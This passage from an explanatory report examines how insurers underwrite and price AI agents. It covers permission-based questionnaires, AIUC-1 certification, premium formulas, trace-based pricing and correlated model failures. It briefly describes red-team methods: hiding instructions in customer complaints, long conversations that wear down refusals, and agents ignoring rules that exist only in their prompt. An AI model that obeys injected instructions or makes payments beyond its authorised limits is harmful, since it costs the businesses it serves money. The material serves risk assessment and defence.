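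| Social engineering, then funds transfer fraud for the rest | $100,000 | $250,000 | $50,000 |
| Authorised payment, outside both policies | $0 | $0 | $400,000 |

The fourth result requires the cyber insurer to pay on top of the crime insurer. Many policies contain an "other insurance" clause, which makes one policy pay only after another or divides the loss between them. If each policy is written to pay last, the insurers may argue about the order, delaying payment to the wholesaler.

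Not every sublimit causes this problem. Beazley's *Insured Policy Schedule* (2026), for a British sports association, gives the same £500,000 limit to business interruption from a security breach and from a system failure, so the classification of an outage wouldn't change the maximum payment. But an AI endorsement can have its own low cap, as in Infosecurity Magazine's example of $500,000 for an AI claim within $5 million of cyber cover. If such a cap also applies to losses that the policy would already have covered in full, adding the endorsement can reduce what the policy pays.

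After a theft like this one, the wholesaler should notify both insurers immediately and describe what happened without classifying it. Reporting it only as social engineering may make it harder to claim under the computer fraud clause later, and notifying the second insurer late can put the claim against that insurer at risk.

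## How do insurers assess and price an agent's permissions?

An underwriter deciding whether to cover an AI agent, on what terms and at what price, has very little claims history to work from. The decision therefore depends heavily on what the agent's credentials allow it to do and on who checks its work.

### What underwriters ask

Insurers commonly base a business's premium on its revenue. Zhu argues that for agents, the premium should also depend on individual permissions, such as the power to start payments, write to outsiders, change live systems, handle sensitive data or control machinery. An agent that can do more without approval is likely to cause more and larger claims.

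Trout and colleagues list questions that an underwriter might put to an applicant. Take an invented online retailer whose agent makes 40,000 payments a year, mostly refunds of around $100. Its answers might look like this:

| Subject | Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Does the agent recommend refunds or pay them? | It pays every refund itself | It pays refunds up to $500 and prepares larger ones for staff |
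| Access | What can its credentials reach? | Any payee, for any amount | Only the card that paid for the order |
| Oversight | How many requests do staff review, and how many do they refuse? | One person approves 300 a day and has never refused one | Staff review ten a day and sometimes refuse one |
| Logs | What could an investigator reconstruct? | The date and amount of each payment | What the model read, what it proposed, and which rule or person allowed it |

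Some of the most useful questions an insurer can ask are about the person responsible for the agent. Trout and colleagues suggest asking who that person is, what powers they have, and whether they can explain basic safeguards such as Meta's rule of two. Their powers matter because a manager who knows the agent is unsafe can do little about it if they can't switch it off.

Applicants often answer questionnaires wrongly, through misunderstanding or dishonesty. Underwriters may also be too optimistic. Nearly half of the underwriters in a Lloyd's Market Association survey thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately, while only one in five businesses in a Deloitte survey reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, and "adequate" is a lower bar than "mature", so the gap is at most weak evidence of over-optimism. Underwriters may also have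 chosen to insure better-run businesses, although Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap.

### What AIUC-1 requires

A certificate can give an underwriter better evidence than a questionnaire. AIUC-1, AIUC's standard for AI agents, has several requirements that bear on permissions:

- **Tool calls.** Requirement D003 tells companies to prevent unsafe or unauthorised tool calls, according to Aguardic, which sells compliance software. MCP Shield, a guide to the standard's second-quarter 2026 update, says the controls include authorising each call, validating its inputs or outputs, and logging it.
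- **Privileges.** CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists safeguards against actions beyond an agent's intended scope and authorised privileges. Companies must also control what users and administrators can do.
- **Identity.** The 2026 update added agent identities that other software can verify cryptographically, and access that an agent receives only when it needs it.
- **Outside parties.** Companies must monitor third parties' access, which matters when an agent connects to new tools while it is running.

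Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, says all seven of the standard's data and privacy requirements are mandatory. AIUC revises the standard every quarter, so an underwriter needs to know which edition a certificate refers to.

The main alternatives to AIUC-1 are less specific or don't set a pass mark. ISO 42001, an international management standard, requires companies to define how they verify an AI system but doesn't mention hallucinations. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework mentions them but is voluntary. Trout and colleagues compare four standards and say only AIUC-1 makes certification depend on scores in standardised tests.

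Even so, a certificate doesn't show how much an agent could lose. Trout and colleagues point out that a certified agent that trades for a brokerage carries very different risks from one that summarises a law firm's documents. The retailer's agent could pass every test and still have access to a $2 million account.

AIUC also has a conflict of interest, because it writes the standard, helps applicants meet it, tests them and arranges the insurance. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group with an AI standard of its own, AIUC's team helps the applicant fix gaps, then runs adversarial tests for problems such as prompt injection, data leakage and unsafe tool calls, and an independent audit of the evidence follows.

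Trout and colleagues disclose that three of them work for AIUC. They argue that insurers have good reason to demand honest tests, because insurers pay when a test misses a problem. This is persuasive for whoever pays the claims, but a company that earns fees from certificates and policies has a reason to pass applicants, unless it also loses money when their agents fail. The insurer carrying the risk should ask for the test results as well as the certificate.

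### From questionnaire to renewal

If the retailer's insurer followed the process that Trout and colleagues recommend, the assessment might go like this:

1. **Questionnaire.** The retailer says staff approve every refund above $500.
2. **First audit.** The auditor finds this rule only in the agent's instructions, where the model can ignore it. The retailer gets time to fix the problem and moves the rule into the payment service.
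3. **Performance evaluation.** Testers give the agent thousands of ordinary refund requests and count the wrong payments. This estimates how often it fails in normal use.
4. **Red teaming.** Testers attack the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in complaints, and record the largest payment they can obtain. They also try long conversations, because an agent that refuses the first request may give in by the tenth.
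5. **Second audit.** The auditor checks the repairs, and the insurer sets its terms.
6. **Policy year.** Testers repeat the technical tests, perhaps every quarter, with new methods of attack. A full audit follows before renewal. If the retailer leaves problems unfixed, it may pay more or lose its cover.

If several agents work together, testers can also feed false data to one of them and see whether the others pass it on. Engineers call this chaos testing.

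Permissions can change between tests. If the retailer starts letting the agent pay suppliers, the insurer may not find out until the next audit. Trout and colleagues therefore want model providers and cloud companies to share usage data with insurers, including which tools an agent calls, how often it takes high-impact actions, and whether requests for human approval appear as intended. Cyber insurers already use automated scans and data from cloud companies to cover smaller firms at lower cost.

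An insurer can also use the same records against the policyholder. Trout and colleagues note that a lapse in certification can give an insurer contractual grounds to refuse a claim. If the retailer switches off the $500 rule during the Christmas rush and the agent then pays a thief, the insurer could argue that it had not agreed to cover the agent without that rule. The retailer should get the insurer's written agreement before making such a change.

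### A pricing formula

Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula for the premium:

```
           severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation
premium =  ------------------------------------------------------------------
                                  1 − profit margin
```

*Severity* is the cost of an incident, *probability* is the chance of one per unit of use, and *exposure* is the amount of use. Their product is the expected loss. The next three factors adjust for the agent's design and safeguards, the industry it works in, and the risk that one failure affects many policyholders at once. An insurer should give a larger discount for a defence such as CaMeL than for a filter that attackers can learn to evade.

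Suppose the retailer's agent makes two mistakes a year that nobody catches, each paying $4,000 instead of $40. There is also a 0.5% chance each year that a fraudster empties the $2 million account. The expected annual loss is

2 × $4,000 + 0.005 × $2,000,000 = $18,000.

Now the payment service caps the agent's payments at $50,000 a day, and staff notice any fraud on the first day. The expected loss falls to

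2 × $4,000 + 0.005 × $50,000 = $8,250.

With a 20% profit margin and the other factors set at 1, the premiums are $22,500 without the cap and about $10,313 with it.

A retention changes the result considerably. If the retailer bears the first $10,000 of each event, it pays for both small mistakes itself, and the insurer pays only for fraud:

| | No daily cap | $50,000 daily cap |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $18,000 | $8,250 |
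| Premium without a retention | $22,500 | $10,313 |
| Insurer's expected payments with a $10,000 retention | $9,950 | $200 |
| Premium with the retention | $12,438 | $250 |
| Expected loss the retailer still bears | $8,050 | $8,050 |

The last premium, $250, would not pay for testing an agent, because the formula leaves out expenses such as audits, brokers' commissions and claims handling. If these came to $4,000, the premium would be ($200 + $4,000) / 0.8 = $5,250. The formula also leaves out retentions and policy limits, so the figures above subtract the retention before applying it. It includes no explicit charge for the capital an insurer needs to survive one very large claim. Without the cap, a single fraud would cost the insurer $1.99 million, or 160 years of the retailer's $12,438 premium.

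The 0.5% chance of fraud is the least reliable number in the example, because red teaming can show how easily an attack succeeds but not how many criminals will try one. If the true chance is 2%, the premium without a cap or retention should be $60,000 instead of $22,500. With the cap, the premium rises only from $10,313 to $11,250. A cap is valuable to an insurer partly because it makes a bad estimate of fraud much less costly.

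The rate of small mistakes is also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that it is below two in 40,000, testers would need about 60,000 trials without a mistake.

The retailer may not get the full 54% reduction that the formula gives for the cap. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers give discounts of up to 25% for excellent security, and nuclear insurers give up to about 40% after engineering inspections. An insurer might reasonably offer less if it can't confirm that the cap stays in place all year.

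### Pricing from the record of each run

A single price for everyone who uses the same agent doesn't reflect how each of them uses it. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing each run from its *trace*, the record of the agent's tool calls and messages.

Software sorts the actions into types, such as reading, writing, deleting or making a payment. It scores each action on five things: how hard it is to reverse, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when in the run it happens, and how clearly an investigator could attribute a loss to it. The irreversibility score multiplies the others, so an action that only reads data adds nothing to the calculated risk. This understates the risk of data misuse, because someone who has read a confidential price list can't unlearn it.

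The software then combines these scores with the value of the customer's assets and the terms of the policy. Unlike the formula from Trout and colleagues, this method includes a deductible and a limit. For a loss *S*, a deductible *D* and a limit *C*, the amount before other adjustments is

min(max(*S* − *D*, 0), *C*).

With a $10,000 deductible and a $1 million limit, the insurer pays $1 million for the $2 million fraud and nothing for a $4,000 mistake. It bases the premium on the expected claim plus a charge for the average claim in the worst 5% of cases.

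Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated runs for four kinds of customer. A flat price for the product missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per run, compared with $569 for the trace-based price. Under flat pricing, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per run, while some financial customers underpaid by up to $55,000. In a market simulation, the low-risk customers left and the flat price rose towards the cost of covering the riskiest.

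These results depend on invented losses. Fixed rules calculated each loss from the trace and the customer's details, and the trace-based price used the same information, so the price should be close to the loss. An expert review left 295 of 300 labels unchanged, which suggests the rules are sensible but not that the dollar amounts are right. Xu and colleagues say the results are useful for comparing pricing methods, not for setting final rates.

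The signal was much weaker in real traces from coding agents. On 5,000 of these, the risk score had an AUC of 0.637, which means it would rank a bad run as riskier than a good one about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The method may be more useful for deciding when to ask for human review. On 1,000 real coding traces, again with calculated losses, asking for review when the expected saving exceeded its cost cut the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. It did as well as a panel of AI reviewers but sent 18.8% of runs for review, compared with the panel's 51.3%. Changing the premium alone didn't reduce these losses, because it only changed who paid for them.

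Xu and colleagues conclude that an insurer can price an agent this way only if the agent has a defined role with limited permissions. The more features an insurer has to track, the more comparable runs it needs, and there is no clear limit on the number of features for an agent that can do anything. The retailer's refund agent could qualify, but an assistant with access to the whole company probably couldn't, even if it had never caused a loss.

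### What incident data can add

Public incident databases rarely record what an incident cost, so they are a poor basis for estimating severity. They also give little information about how often ordinary use goes wrong. The records behind *Coverage Without Casualties?* probably underrepresent gradual failures such as model drift.

AIUC tried to estimate the trend in incidents relative to use by comparing an index of each. From 2023 to 2025, incidents grew by about 100% a year and use by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years ((2 / 4.5)² ≈ 0.20). Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions and combine very different kinds of incident. Total incidents still roughly doubled each year, so an insurer that charges by revenue could see its claims grow much faster than its premiums.

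Insurers could learn more by pooling their claims. Insurers and doctors did this for US anaesthesia through the Closed Claims Project, and used the results to improve practice. Anaesthesia deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Trout and colleagues say the project is widely regarded as a major cause, though its effect can't be separated from other medical progress using these figures alone. They want a similar shared database for AI, but expect competition to discourage insurers from contributing. Zhu says insurers should record AI-specific causes from the first claim, because they may not be able to separate out early losses filed under "cyber" or "professional error" later.

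### When one failure hits every policyholder

Leung and colleagues use six conditions to judge whether private insurers can cover a risk, adapted from a list that Berliner published in 1982. Narrow permissions help with some of them:

| Condition | Effect of narrow permissions on the retailer's risk |
|---|---|
| Losses happen by chance | Little |
| The insurer can estimate their frequency and size | A cap makes the size easier to estimate, but not the frequency |
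| Policyholders' losses are independent | Little, because many agents use the same models |
| The largest possible loss has a limit | A cap can set one for stolen payments |
| Buyers can afford a premium that covers the risk | A lower expected loss reduces the premium |
| Cover doesn't encourage deliberate or careless losses | Enforced limits help if the owner can't quietly remove them |

The third condition is the hardest to meet. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google provide the models for more than 80% of business use. A faulty update at one of them could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day. Cloud outages and flaws in widely used tools could do the same, and a single court ruling could make many policyholders liable at once. Agents from different companies could also trigger chains of errors in one another, a problem few researchers study full-time.

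If an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $100,000 in a year, it can expect to pay $1 million a year on average. If the losses are independent, the total exceeds $2 million in fewer than one year in 500. If one shared fault causes them all, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $100 million in the other. At a 20% profit margin, it would collect $1.25 million a year, so the $100 million loss would equal 80 years of premiums. Adding more customers who use the same model would only increase the loss in that year.

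Some features of the market reduce this danger. Many developers keep a second provider's model ready in case the first fails, and providers often fix faults quickly. A backup helps during an outage, but much less when a model keeps running and makes plausible mistakes. Permissions can also limit the total loss. If a cap held each customer's loss in the example to $10,000, the shared fault would cost $10 million instead of $100 million.

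Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures of upstream models, including hallucinations, outages and systemic defects. This would protect the insurer but could remove much of the cover a buyer wants. When the retailer's agent reads $40.00 as $4,000, the insurer could call it a hallucination by the underlying model. The retailer could reply that its own software had extracted the figure badly. Replaying the text through the model without that software might not show which of them caused the error.

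A better exclusion for the retailer would apply only when the same model fault causes losses at many companies. The insurer would still cover isolated mistakes, but someone would have to define "many" and prove the common cause. Insurers can also limit the total cover they sell to users of any one provider, or pass a fixed share of premiums and claims to a reinsurer. Zhu recommends both while loss data remain scarce. Reinsurers face the same concentration of risk if they accept similar policies from many insurers.

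### Does insurance make policyholders safer?

Cyber insurance offers the closest evidence on whether underwriting reduces losses. Trout and colleagues compare the *loss ratios* of 20 large US cyber insurance groups, meaning the share of premiums spent on claims and legal defence. The quarter of groups with the lowest ratios averaged 29% below the market. The gap between the best and worst quarters of groups widened from 53 percentage points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, when ransomware attacks surged. Trout and colleagues attribute this partly to better choice of customers, required security controls and advice on preventing losses.

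Comparing loss ratios doesn't establish that the best insurers make their customers safer. If you rank any 20 insurers by loss ratio, the best quarter will be below the average, even if they differ only by luck. An insurer can also lower its ratio by charging more, covering less or choosing safer customers, none of which makes anyone safer. Trout and colleagues argue that accurate pricing alone can't explain such large differences, but that doesn't rule out the other explanations.

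They also cite a survey of German businesses in which insured firms' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. This evidence is more relevant because it measures losses rather than insurers' profits. But firms that buy insurance may already take security more seriously, and insurers may turn away firms that don't.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that many scholars doubt cyber insurance has reduced harm. One reason is that it can encourage crime, since an attacker may demand a larger ransom from a company whose insurer will pay. This objection applies to thieves who manipulate agents, but not to an agent's own mistakes. With mistakes, the greater danger is that an insured owner becomes careless, as Zhu warns. A retention discourages carelessness by leaving the owner with part of each loss.

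Competition can also weaken underwriting. When cover is cheap and insurers are competing for customers, an insurer that demands strict controls may lose business to one that doesn't. Trout and colleagues think cyber insurers could have spread multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, much earlier if they had agreed on minimum requirements. They expect the same problem with limits on agents' access to tools and data, and want reinsurers to insist on the same minimum requirements across insurers.

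Insurers could test their influence more directly with agents. An insurer could require a new payment control from half of its renewing customers, chosen at random, and from the others six months later. Claims might be too rare to show a difference in that time, but the insurer could also compare the number and size of each group's wrong payments.
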